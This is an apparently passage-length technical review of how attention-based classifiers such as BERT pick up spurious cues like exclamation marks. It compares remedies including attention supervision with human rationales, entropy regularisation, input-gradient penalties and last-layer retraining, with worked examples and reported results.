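The gap between positive and negative reviews in the share of attention on meaningless tokens matters as much as the total share. With the recurrent convolutional encoder, reweighting left about a fifth of the attention on these tokens, but the share was almost the same for both labels, so it no longer indicated the label. Training with random attention reduced the totals more than reweighting did but left a larger gap.

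Each remedy also has a weakness on other data. Bai and colleagues applied both to a method that explains a classifier by selecting a few words or pixels, and measured how often the classifier gave its original answer from the selection alone. For film reviews, using random attention first raised this rate from 48.8% to 97.1%, and reweighting raised it to 94.3%. For handwritten digits, random attention lowered it from 94.9% to 66.3%, while reweighting raised it to 99.8%. The later layers probably learned little from random selections of pixels, because a few random pixels seldom reveal a digit, whereas a few random words often reveal the tone of a review.

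Neither remedy needs human rationales, but neither would correct attention to the exclamation mark. Bai and colleagues define the ideal attention weights as those that let an unbiased predictor come closest to the label. If exclamation marks predict the label best in the training data, attention trained toward this ideal should select them.

### Which token gradient descent selects

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies where this process ends for a single attention layer. It multiplies each token's value by the label, written as +1 or −1, and defines the best token in a text as the one with the highest product. In the three-token example the products are 1, 2 and 0, so the exclamation mark is the best token by this definition.

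They first hold the values fixed and train only the attention parameters. As the limit on the size of these parameters increases, the lowest-loss solution approaches one that puts all the attention on the best token in each training text, provided there are no ties. The parameters approach a max-margin solution, which separates the scores of the selected tokens from the rest as widely as possible for parameters of a given size.

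Gradient descent doesn't always find this solution. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that it can settle on tokens that are only locally best, meaning better than the tokens whose keys are closest to theirs in a certain sense. The result therefore depends on where training starts. A lucky start could in principle lead a model to "superb" instead of the exclamation mark, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this, because it defines a good token only by the label and the value.

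*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) reaches a more encouraging conclusion under the strong assumption that each training text contains exactly one relevant token, which agrees with the label. If the attention parameters converge in direction, they converge to the max-margin direction that selects these relevant tokens. But "important" in the title means important for predicting the training labels, so an actor's name that occurs only in positive reviews would qualify as relevant, just as "superb" does.

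Concentrating attention on a few tokens can make a model fragile even without a spurious pattern. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes a task in which every token in a text belongs to a vocabulary used only for that text's label. Any token identifies the label, so any attention weights can solve the task, including equal ones. A Transformer with one layer and one head still concentrates its attention on a few tokens, and changing a single token can easily flip its prediction. The effect gradually disappears with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrate on different tokens. Single-head results therefore may not apply to large models.

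### Fitting noise harmlessly and harmfully

Attention can also memorise mislabelled examples. In some conditions this does no damage to accuracy on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting.

In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) studied texts with one signal token that indicates the true class and one or more noise tokens drawn at random. They flipped a small share of the training labels and trained both the attention and the values. In one simulation with 200 examples, the model fitted the labels of the correctly labelled examples after one step of gradient descent, and those of the mislabelled ones as well after two. It did this by attending to the signal token in the correctly labelled examples and to the noise token in the mislabelled ones. Memorising the noise tokens is harmless here because random vectors with very many dimensions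 are almost at right angles to each other, so what the model memorised about one noise token has almost no effect on a new text.

Whether this works depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, here the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of a noise vector. Magen and colleagues prove that a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough, ignoring constant factors, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so a model with more training data can succeed with a weaker signal. Well below that threshold, the max-margin solution still fits every training label but misclassifies at least one in sixteen new, correctly labeled examples.

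Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, wanted to know whether attention can do this without help from the classifier, so they held the classifier fixed. Their texts also include a confusing token that points weakly to the wrong class. They trained on 20 examples with a label-noise rate of 20% and got three different results:

- With a strong signal, the model attended to the relevant token everywhere. It reached 80% accuracy on the training labels and 100% on new data, so it had ignored the noise.
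- With a moderate signal, it fitted all the training labels, attending to the confusing token in mislabelled examples, and still reached 100% on new data.
- With a weak signal, it fitted all the training labels, sometimes by attending to irrelevant tokens, and reached only 87% on new data.

In the moderate case, the theory predicts that the model fits the training labels long before it generalises well. The extra training time grows exponentially as the signal weakens, so a developer who stops when the training error reaches zero may stop too early.

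Sakamoto and Sato also retrained only the last attention layer of pretrained image and text models, on datasets with 10% label noise. On handwritten digits, the models fitted the training data closely, and test accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91.4% as the training set grew from 20 to 1,000 examples. On news articles, the training loss was zero at every size, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% as the training set grew. Larger training sets contained more wrong labels, and the way the model fitted them lowered its accuracy on the news articles. These results agree with the theory but don't test its thresholds, because the signal-to-noise ratio of real data is unknown.

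This work concerns memorised noise, so it offers no reassurance about spurious patterns. The noise tokens in these proofs have no relation to the true label, and the test data come from the same source as the training data. An exclamation mark that appears in 80% of positive reviews acts as signal in such data, so a higher signal-to-noise ratio would help the model learn it.

### Faults outside the attention weights

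Most of these results come from models with one attention layer and often one head, trained on artificial data. Bai and colleagues used real reviews but let attention fall on only nine tokens, which made a code for the label unusually advantageous. The gradient formula holds for any softmax attention head in a model of any size. But in a large model, $g$ depends on everything that comes after the head, and other heads may already supply what this one lacks. The formula then predicts which way a score will move at a given step, but not whether the whole model will end up relying on a spurious pattern.

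Networks without attention can also learn spurious patterns. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) analyses a two-layer network of this kind. If most training examples contain the spurious feature, the network's outputs for those examples approach their labels considerably faster than its outputs for the rest. The difference is large enough to tell the two groups apart early in training. A model with attention can learn spurious patterns in the same way through its other layers.

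In the three-token example, too, the error comes partly from the values. With the weights back at one third each and the spurious value reversed to −2, the output is −1/3, so the model still gets the review wrong even though its attention favours no token. The error can be corrected either by giving "superb" more than twice the weight of the punctuation mark, or by keeping the weights equal and shrinking the punctuation mark's value until it is smaller in size than the value of "superb". If the vector for "superb" already contains information about the punctuation mark from an earlier layer, changing the attention weights may not be enough.

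## The view that attention needs its own training target

A model can give the same answers on the training data with very different attention weights, and some of those weights will lead to wrong answers when a spurious pattern no longer holds. The task loss can't distinguish the good weights from the bad ones because it measures only the answers. Supporters of attention supervision conclude that training needs information from outside the task loss, and that the direct way to supply it is to specify which tokens should get the weight.

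### Why the task loss leaves the choice open

In the three-token example, weighting the tokens equally and putting all the weight on "superb" give the same output, so both have the same task loss. If the punctuation mark's value changes from 2 to −2, only the second still gives the right label.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that the weights in real attention heads can also change without changing the output. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one per token. When there are more tokens than independent directions among those vectors, other weights give exactly the same sum. According to *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), infinitely many sets of weights do so whenever a text has more tokens than the head has dimensions. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so this applies to most full-length film reviews.

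These proofs concern one input at a time, so they leave open whether ordinary training produces different solutions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested this by training models to predict the next bracket in strings of nested brackets. The intuitive method is to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. Their two-layer Transformers reached at least 97% accuracy with various attention patterns, typically not the intuitive one. The researchers also proved that, under some assumptions about the first layer, a model can predict optimally at every length only if matching brackets cancel each other out in the second layer. Even equal attention weights can meet it. When they added a loss that pushed attention towards this condition, the models did better on strings of new lengths.

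This is probably the cleanest evidence for the view, because the extra loss favoured solutions that also worked on sequences longer than those in training. But the target came from a theorem about brackets, and no such theorem is known for film reviews. Training attention towards the last unmatched bracket would have imposed a pattern that the task doesn't require.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call a task underspecified when several models fit the data but will behave differently on other data. To find such models, they trained copies of one network with a penalty that pushed each copy to use different features. On questions about photographs, three copies gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the image. They argue that choosing between such models requires added knowledge about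 the task. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had earlier added such knowledge by penalising a model's sensitivity to inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, work out what this kind of knowledge is worth. Suppose an expert requires that a model's output barely respond to background pixels. Let $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ be the set of models that break this rule by at most $\tau$ on average. If the slack from checking the rule on a finite sample is left out, their bound on the trained model's error is

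$$\text{err}(\hat h)\;\le\;\text{err}(h^*_\tau)+2R_n(\mathcal{H}_\tau)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $h^*_\tau$ is the best model in the set, $n$ is the number of labelled examples, and $R_n$ measures how easily models in the set can fit random labels. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A good rule makes the set smaller, which lowers $R_n$, so the developer needs fewer labels, but a bad rule excludes the accurate models and raises the first term. The bound covers new data from the same source, so it supports the claim that explanations reduce the number of labels needed, but it doesn't directly support the claim that they help on shifted data.

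The case for supervision is weakest at its last step. Underspecification shows that a developer has to add information, but not that attention is the best place to add it. Teney and colleagues also list data from several sources and edited examples as ways to add information.

### From translation to hate speech

The first supervised attention models translated Chinese into English, and their designers wanted better word alignment. In *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) pointed out that attention has to choose source words before the model knows the next translated word, whereas older alignment programs see both complete sentences. On hand-aligned sentences, one of these programs had an alignment error rate of 30.6%, compared with 50.6% for the network's attention. Liu and colleagues trained the attention to match the program's output,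 which cut the network's error rate to 43.3% and improved its translations.

*Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* reports that attention and translation have to be trained together. Joint training raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 35.6 to 36.8 on one test set. Training attention on the alignments first, then freezing it while training the rest of the model, lowered the score to 28.6. So a plausible target can hurt translation when the other layers can't also shape attention.

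Researchers then replaced word alignments with human rationales. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, learned to convert rationales into attention weights on tasks with plenty of data, then did the same conversion on tasks with little. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, found that a model's attention often missed the words that expressed feeling, and trained it directly on words that annotators had marked. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges preferred explanations from supervised attention to those from ordinary attention. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, aimed mainly for accuracy on other datasets.

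Much of the current work is on hate speech and moral language. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) supervises attention with words that annotators marked as morally relevant. *X-MuTeST* (2026) starts with human rationales and later replaces them with targets from the model's own explanations. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a separate component that predicts which words people would mark, and a learned coefficient that mixes this prediction with the encoder's attention. If the task loss also trains that coefficient, training can reduce the weight of the human guidance whenever it doesn't help predict the labels. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that this kind of supervision has mixed effects on accuracy.

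### Building the target

Almost all of these methods add a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{attention}}$$

The second term compares the attention weights $a_i$ with a target $t_i$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The model needs rationales only during training.

Annotators usually give each token a mark $e_i$ of 1 or 0, while attention weights have to sum to one. Stacey and colleagues divide each mark by the total:

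$$t_i=\frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}$$

For "The plot is thin and the acting dreadful!", with "thin" and "dreadful" marked, the target is 1/2 on each of those words and zero elsewhere.

Other researchers apply a softmax to the marks, which gives a marked token only 2.72 times as much weight as an unmarked one, however long the text is. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on film reviews that average 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. For a review of that size, the softmax target puts about 16% of the weight on the marked tokens, compared with 7% under equal attention and 100% when the marks are divided by their total.

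Some examples have no rationale. Zhong and colleagues use equal weights as the target when a sentence expresses no feeling between the two people or things in question. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* drops the attention loss for harmless posts, so attention can still fall on a spurious word in them.

### Choosing the layer and heads

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 sets of attention weights for every token. Most studies supervise the classification token's weights. BERT adds this token to each text and uses its final vector to predict the label, so these weights most directly influence which words affect the prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that researchers expect these weights to change most when BERT learns a new task.

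There is less agreement about which layers and heads to supervise. Stacey and colleagues got better results from the final layer than from earlier ones. They supervised each head in turn, then supervised only those that benefited most (three in BERT), which left the other heads free to do something else. The hate-speech model in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* uses one head in layer 8, although other heads and layers 6 to 11 gave similar results.

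Herrewijnen and colleagues supervise the average over all heads in the last layer. This constrains each head only loosely, because if one head of twelve puts all its weight on the exclamation mark, it adds only 1/12 to the average. *X-MuTeST* computes the supervised weights from the similarity between each word's vector and the classification token's vector, so they are not the weights of any head in the encoder. Either method could make attention look convincing without changing the other ways the model can reach its prediction.

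### Five attention losses

Herrewijnen and colleagues compare five ways of measuring the gap between attention and its target. The formulas below leave out constant factors, and the one for order loss is simplified.

| Loss | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sum_i (a_i-t_i)^2$ | Large gaps much more than small ones |
| Absolute error | $\sum_i \lvert a_i-t_i\rvert$ | Every gap in proportion to its size |
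| KL divergence | $\sum_i t_i\log(t_i/a_i)$ | Too little weight on a target token, without limit as that weight nears zero |
| Order loss | $\sum_{i\,\text{marked}}\sum_{j\,\text{unmarked}}\max(0,\,a_j-a_i)$ | An unmarked token that outweighs a marked one |
| Attention mass | $\sum_{i\,\text{unmarked}} a_i$ | The total weight on unmarked tokens |

Attention mass does not depend on how the weight is divided among the marked tokens, so a model can put all of it on "dreadful" and none on "thin" without a penalty. Order loss constrains the weights even less. It is zero when "superb" gets 51% of the weight and the exclamation mark gets 49%, yet the output would be −0.47 if the exclamation mark's value changed to −2.

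KL divergence gives the strongest correction when attention neglects a token it should attend to. Suppose attention has already settled on the exclamation mark, with a weight of 0.97, leaving 0.02 on "superb" and 0.01 on the remaining token. If the target puts all the weight on "superb", the gradient on its score is −0.98λ with KL divergence but only −0.08λ with squared error. Like the task loss, squared error gives almost no gradient to a token with almost no weight.

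The ranking of the losses varies across studies. Liu and colleagues got their best translations with cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as KL divergence when the target is fixed, and their worst with squared error. Stacey and colleagues found that squared error worked better than KL divergence. Herrewijnen and colleagues found no loss that was best overall.

### The three-token example with a target

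Let the target put all the weight on "superb", so that $t=(1,0,0)$, and use KL divergence. Its gradient on each score is $\lambda(a_i-t_i)$. Adding the task gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=a_i\,g\,(v_i-o)+\lambda\,(a_i-t_i)$$

With equal weights, the gradient on the exclamation mark's score is $-0.090+\lambda/3$, so gradient descent still raises that score unless λ exceeds about 0.27. The gradient on the score of "superb" is $-2\lambda/3$, so that score rises with any positive λ. At λ = 0.1, both scores rise at the first step, and the score of "superb" rises slightly faster.

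If the values stay fixed and training continues until the combined loss stops falling, the weights end up as follows:

| λ | Weight on "superb" | Weight on the exclamation mark | Output if the punctuation mark's value becomes −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.27 or more | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Weak supervision ends in a compromise between the two losses, and more training does not remove it. The row for λ = 0.1 is the most worrying because a developer would see that "superb" has the largest weight and might conclude that supervision had worked. But the exclamation mark's value is twice as large as that of "superb", so the output still follows the punctuation. The prediction stays correct after the reversal only if "superb" gets more than two thirds of the weight, which requires a λ of about 0.14.

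The λ needed also depends on the strength of the spurious token, which the developer usually doesn't know. If the token's value were 4 instead of 2, removing all its weight would take a λ of about 0.81. A softmax target makes the correction harder in another way, because it assigns 0.58 to "superb" and 0.21 to each of the other tokens. λ then has to reach 0.74 before the exclamation mark's score stops rising at the first step, and even a very large λ leaves it with about a fifth of the weight.

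The formula also provides the best mechanical argument for supervision. Its attention term doesn't include $g$, the gradient of the task loss with respect to the output. When a network has memorised its training exceptions, $g$ is close to zero and the task loss no longer corrects attention, but the attention loss still does. Once the exclamation mark has no attention weight, its value gets no further updates through this head, so the weight and value stop strengthening each other.

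### Choosing λ

Published values of λ are hard to compare because the attention losses differ so much in size. For an untrained BERT on film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues measured an attention mass of 0.99 and a mean squared error of 0.0000008. They rescaled the attention loss to start equal to the task loss before searching for λ. Even so, the best λ for KL divergence on these reviews ranged from 0.28 with 500 training examples to 11.2 with all 1,472. Stacey and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 1.8 and chose 1.0 for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa, a later model of the same family.

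Deciding which measure to optimise when choosing λ is harder. Stacey and colleagues chose λ by performance on validation data from the same source as the training data, as did Herrewijnen and colleagues. Teney and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, such data can't identify the model that will do best after a shift. In the three-token example, this method would wrongly set λ to zero, because that value gives the lowest task loss on ordinary reviews.

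*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* shows the difficulty on real posts. As λ increased from 0 to 100, the correlation between attention and human rationales rose from −0.08 to 0.65, but the F1 score on same-source test data barely changed. This supports the claim that very different attention weights can fit the same data, but the same result would be expected if these weights hardly affected the model's predictions.

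In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) choose the λ that gives the highest product of validation accuracy and one minus the attention loss. This criterion favors agreement with the attention target, which helps only if the target is right. A small validation set from a different source would be a better guide, if the developer can get one.

### What targets cost and where they go wrong

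| Source of the target | Human work | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | Marking words in each text | Missing words and disagreement |
| Segmentation masks | Outlining the object in each image | Excludes useful context, includes anything printed on the object |
| Maps from a vision-language model | Writing a few prompts | Biases of the model that makes the maps |
| Yes-or-no feedback | One short answer per person and image | "No" doesn't say where to look instead |

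Human rationales cost more to collect than labels, but a developer may not need many. Zhong and colleagues got half of their improvement from a small number of them. Stacey and colleagues used written explanations that already existed to mark words in the sentences the model had to compare. For example, they used the explanation "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" to mark "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

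For images, the methods that need less annotation labour train heatmaps instead of attention weights, so they show how much work targets take but not how well attention supervision works. Drawing precise outlines is laborious, so Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, asked people a single question instead. Two people looked at each image with the model's heatmap on it and answered, for example, whether the highlight was mainly on the bird. Lee and colleagues dropped images on which the two disagreed. They recruited 5,893 people for three datasets, and on the largest, answers for a tenth of the images were enough to outperform earlier methods.

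Let $M$ be the original heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1, and $M'$ the heatmap during the new training. For each image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{yes}}=\sum M'(1-M),\qquad L_{\text{no}}=\sum M'M$$

The loss penalises heat outside the old highlight after a "yes" and inside it after a "no". If the old highlight was on the lake, moving it to the trees avoids the penalty after a "no" just as well as moving it to the bird. The model has to learn which move is right from the labels and from the images that received a "yes".

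Yang and colleagues use no annotators. They prompt a vision-language model, which links images to text, with the word "digit" and use the resulting map as the target for a small image classifier. But some human knowledge enters through the prompts, and they knew the spurious pattern in both of their datasets beforehand. In one, it is a grey patch at the edge of the image, and their list of background prompts includes "corner patch". In the other, it is the digit's colour, which a map of the digit's location can't exclude, so they reduced the map to the digit's outline. They also acknowledge that the vision-language model may pass on its own biases.

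### Disagreement and missing marks

A training target for attention assumes that there is a right place to look, but annotators often disagree about where it is, and the usual majority vote hides their disagreement. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of social media posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on rationales was 0.49 among the three annotators of each English post and 0.62 between the two experts who marked the Portuguese posts.

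Suppose three people mark the review of the thin plot. All of them mark "dreadful", two mark "thin" and one marks "plot". The target depends on how the developer combines their marks:

| Method | "plot" | "thin" | "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any annotator's mark counts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Soft target (share of all marks) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Soft targets are a good reply to the objection that no single rationale is correct, because attention weights are continuous and can give a minority opinion a small weight. Muscato and colleagues tested soft targets with the attention-supervision method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales*. On the English posts, a score for how well attention ranked the marked words above the others rose from 0.753 to 0.798, while accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.684. On the Portuguese posts, the score fell from 0.831 to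 0.814 and accuracy barely changed.

Soft targets seem to help more where annotators disagree more, which is plausible because a majority vote discards more information there. But the evidence is thin, because Muscato and colleagues used one random seed, and their soft versions also changed the labels and the loss function, so the soft targets may not explain the differences.

Soft targets can't correct an omission that all the annotators share. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that rationales may be incomplete, so words that nobody marked can also be good reasons for the label. If a review calls a film "superb and moving!" and everyone marks only "superb", the target for "moving" is zero, the same as for the exclamation mark. A λ large enough to remove attention from the spurious exclamation mark will then also remove it from "moving", which is genuine evidence.

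## The views that the task loss is enough or that the correction belongs elsewhere

Some researchers accept that models learn spurious patterns but do not want to supervise attention. Some of them think a model trained only on the task loss will learn sound patterns if it is well pretrained and the data are broad enough. They attribute any gain from an attention loss to ordinary regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training data. Others think developers should remove a spurious pattern where it arises, which may be in the input, the final layer or the attention formula.

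### Broader data and better pretraining

The gradient used to argue against the task loss can also support the view that the task loss is enough. In the three-token example, suppose the punctuation mark agrees with the label in only half of the training reviews. At weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the average gradient is +0.19 on the mark's score and −0.16 on the score of "superb". Gradient descent therefore moves weight from the mark to "superb" even without an attention target, and the task loss is lowest when all the weight is on "superb". On this view, the model learned to attend to the exclamation mark because all the reviews came from one website, and adding reviews from other websites would correct it.

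Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They used Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photos cut out and placed on land or water backgrounds, and varied how often the background matched the type of bird in training. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network classifies worst.

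| Training birds on a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test photos | Worst-group accuracy, birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any mismatched backgrounds, yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It could tell the birds apart but relied on the background when there was one. All three networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which probably supplied much of this ability. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results with networks that were not pretrained, using images that show a handwritten digit (the spurious feature) above a second picture (the core feature). When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training images, the network's internal features still contained nearly all the information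 needed to classify the second picture. When the digit always agreed and the second picture was a car or truck, much less of that information was available.

These experiments changed the balance of one known pattern, which is easier than broadening a dataset. Adding reviews from more websites helps only if the websites differ in how people use exclamation marks. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining reduced its reliance on surface patterns but didn't end it.

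Cleaner data may matter as much as broader data. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some Waterbirds images were mislabelled and that others had a second bird in the background photo. After they corrected the labels and removed the images with several birds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% reported in earlier work. Their training set-up may explain part of the difference, but bad data probably caused some of the failure on this benchmark.

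People who favour the task loss also worry that human marks exclude valid cues, such as helpful context. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a classifier to rely less on backgrounds, its accuracy on ordinary photos fell slightly, because the background helps to identify the objects in those photos.

### Why noise or flatter attention can help

An attention loss might raise accuracy just by constraining attention, whatever the target. Ross and colleagues mention a similar effect with their penalty on a model's sensitivity to inputs marked as irrelevant. If someone marks every input, the penalty contains no information about the task, but it can still improve generalisation by making the model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

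Noise in the attention weights can have a similar effect. Suppose each weight receives a small random change with variance $\sigma^2$ at every training step. For logistic loss, the expected loss then rises by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\sigma^2\sum_i v_i^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The extra term penalises large values. In the three-token example, the exclamation mark's value accounts for four fifths of the sum, so noise pushes that value down hardest, but it would do the same to a genuine word with a value of 2. Noise also makes memorisation harder, because a fit that depends on the exact weights in one review fails when those weights keep changing. An exclamation mark that appears in thousands of reviews survives this much better, since the noise averages out.

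Flatter attention helps when the genuine evidence is spread over several tokens. For example, a positive review might contain four genuine words of value 1 and a reversed punctuation mark of value −2. If the mark has 70% of the weight, the output is −1.1 and the prediction is wrong. Equal weights give an output of 0.4, so the prediction is right.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, turned this idea into a training method for hate-speech classifiers. Such classifiers often treat the name of a group as evidence of hatred, so they flag harmless sentences by Muslims or women about themselves. The method rewards high entropy, which measures how evenly a token spreads its attention:

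$$L=L_{\text{task}}-\alpha\sum_{\ell}H^{\ell},\qquad H=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$$

Here $H^\ell$ is the average entropy over all tokens in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one token and highest when the weights are equal. Attanasio and colleagues average the heads and apply a second softmax before computing the entropy.

They tested BERT with and without this term on template sentences in which each group's name appears equally often in hateful and harmless statements. The bias score below measures how well the model ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones when both mention the same group, where 50 is chance. The F1 scores are for the hateful class on ordinary test posts.

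| Dataset | Bias score, BERT | Bias score, with entropy term | F1, BERT | F1, with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0 | 80.1 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 | 48.6 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Hate speech, English | 69.4 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 91.9 |

The English bias scores improved considerably, but the Italian model stayed at chance. In the last row, 88% of the posts are hateful, so a classifier that labels every post hateful would get an F1 of about 94, which makes the large F1 gain there less impressive.

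The method's main advantage is that it needs no list of words that might cause trouble. Attanasio and colleagues compared it with a method that reduces the importance of listed group names. With the full list, the list-based method had a bias score of 78.1 on English misogyny. When they removed "women" and "woman" from the list, the score fell to 68.6, worse than untreated BERT's. So incomplete human knowledge can be worse than none, which is also a concern about rationales.

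Entropy regularisation limits how much any single token can dominate, but it doesn't favour "superb" over the exclamation mark. In the three-token example, a plain entropy term with $\alpha=0.2$ leaves 63% of the weight on the exclamation mark, and $\alpha=1$ leaves 42%. Even equal weights would not be enough once the mark's value becomes −2. Only a comparison with random attention targets can show whether an attention loss does more than flatten the weights.

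### Penalising or hiding the inputs a model used

The oldest of the methods that correct something other than attention acts on the model's response to its input. Ross and colleagues add this term to the loss for each example:

$$\lambda\sum_d\left(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\right)^2$$

$A_d$ is 1 if someone has marked input $x_d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The derivative measures how much a small change in $x_d$ would change the predictions, regardless of which layers carry the information.

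They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test. With the penalty and the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for that network on digits without squares. This is a strong result, but on an artificial problem where the marks are exactly right. The penalty also only limits how much the model responds to small changes in a feature, so the model can still change its answer when the feature disappears.

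Ross and colleagues also tried to do without human annotations. They trained one network, identified the inputs it was most sensitive to, and trained a second network to avoid relying on those inputs. On the digits, the second network recovered the ordinary accuracy. But someone still has to decide which network uses the right features, because the first may be the better one.

MaskTune, by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, uses a similar idea. It computes an attention heatmap with a variant of Grad-CAM, covers the most important pixels in each training image, and trains the finished network for one more pass through the covered images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. In a simpler test with digits, covering random areas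 worked much less well than covering those the heatmap marked as important. But the method covers whatever the network used, including genuine features, so it encourages the network to use more features without directing it to the right ones.

### Retraining the last layer

If a network has already learned the core features, the problem may be how its final layer combines them. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network as usual, then replace the final classification layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. Retraining this layer takes only minutes because the rest of the network stays fixed.

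| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

These are large gains for such a small change, although average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. No part of the method concerns attention, and the last two rows come from BERT, so a Transformer can rely much less on a spurious pattern without any change to its attention parameters.

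In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both the original training data and the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining generally helped only when the retraining data were more balanced than the original data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the retrained networks' worst-group accuracy also closely followed that of networks trained in the ordinary way on equally balanced data. Most of the gain from last-layer retraining therefore comes from the balanced sample rather than from the restriction to one layer. This fits the view that the task loss is enough when the data are balanced.

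Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

The three-token example shows one way this can happen. If the attention weights are fixed at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the last layer receives only the weighted average, positive reviews give 1.6 when the punctuation mark agrees with the label and −1.2 when it doesn't. Negative reviews give −1.6 and 1.2, respectively. Because the average mixes the core token with the spurious one, no threshold separates the positive reviews from the negative ones, so no new last layer can classify all four cases correctly, even with perfectly balanced data.

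### Attention pooling after training

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, argue that this mixing is common in convolutional image networks. Just before the last layer, these networks average their features equally over all positions in the image, which combines the features of a bird in the centre with those of water at the edges.

Their method, DAR, replaces the equal weights with attention weights. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes its convolutional layers, and inserts a small attention module that computes a weight for each position from the features there. The developer then trains this module and a new last layer with the task loss on a small balanced set, without annotations of where the object is.

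To measure reliance, Chew and Wang used images that combine a digit (spurious) with an ordinary object (core), and swapped each part for one from another image. They then calculated what share of the resulting change in output came from the object. The object's share was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% after last-layer retraining and 95.2% with DAR, almost the same as for a network trained without the spurious pattern (95.6%). When they trained the attention module to predict the digit instead, the share fell to 6.1%.

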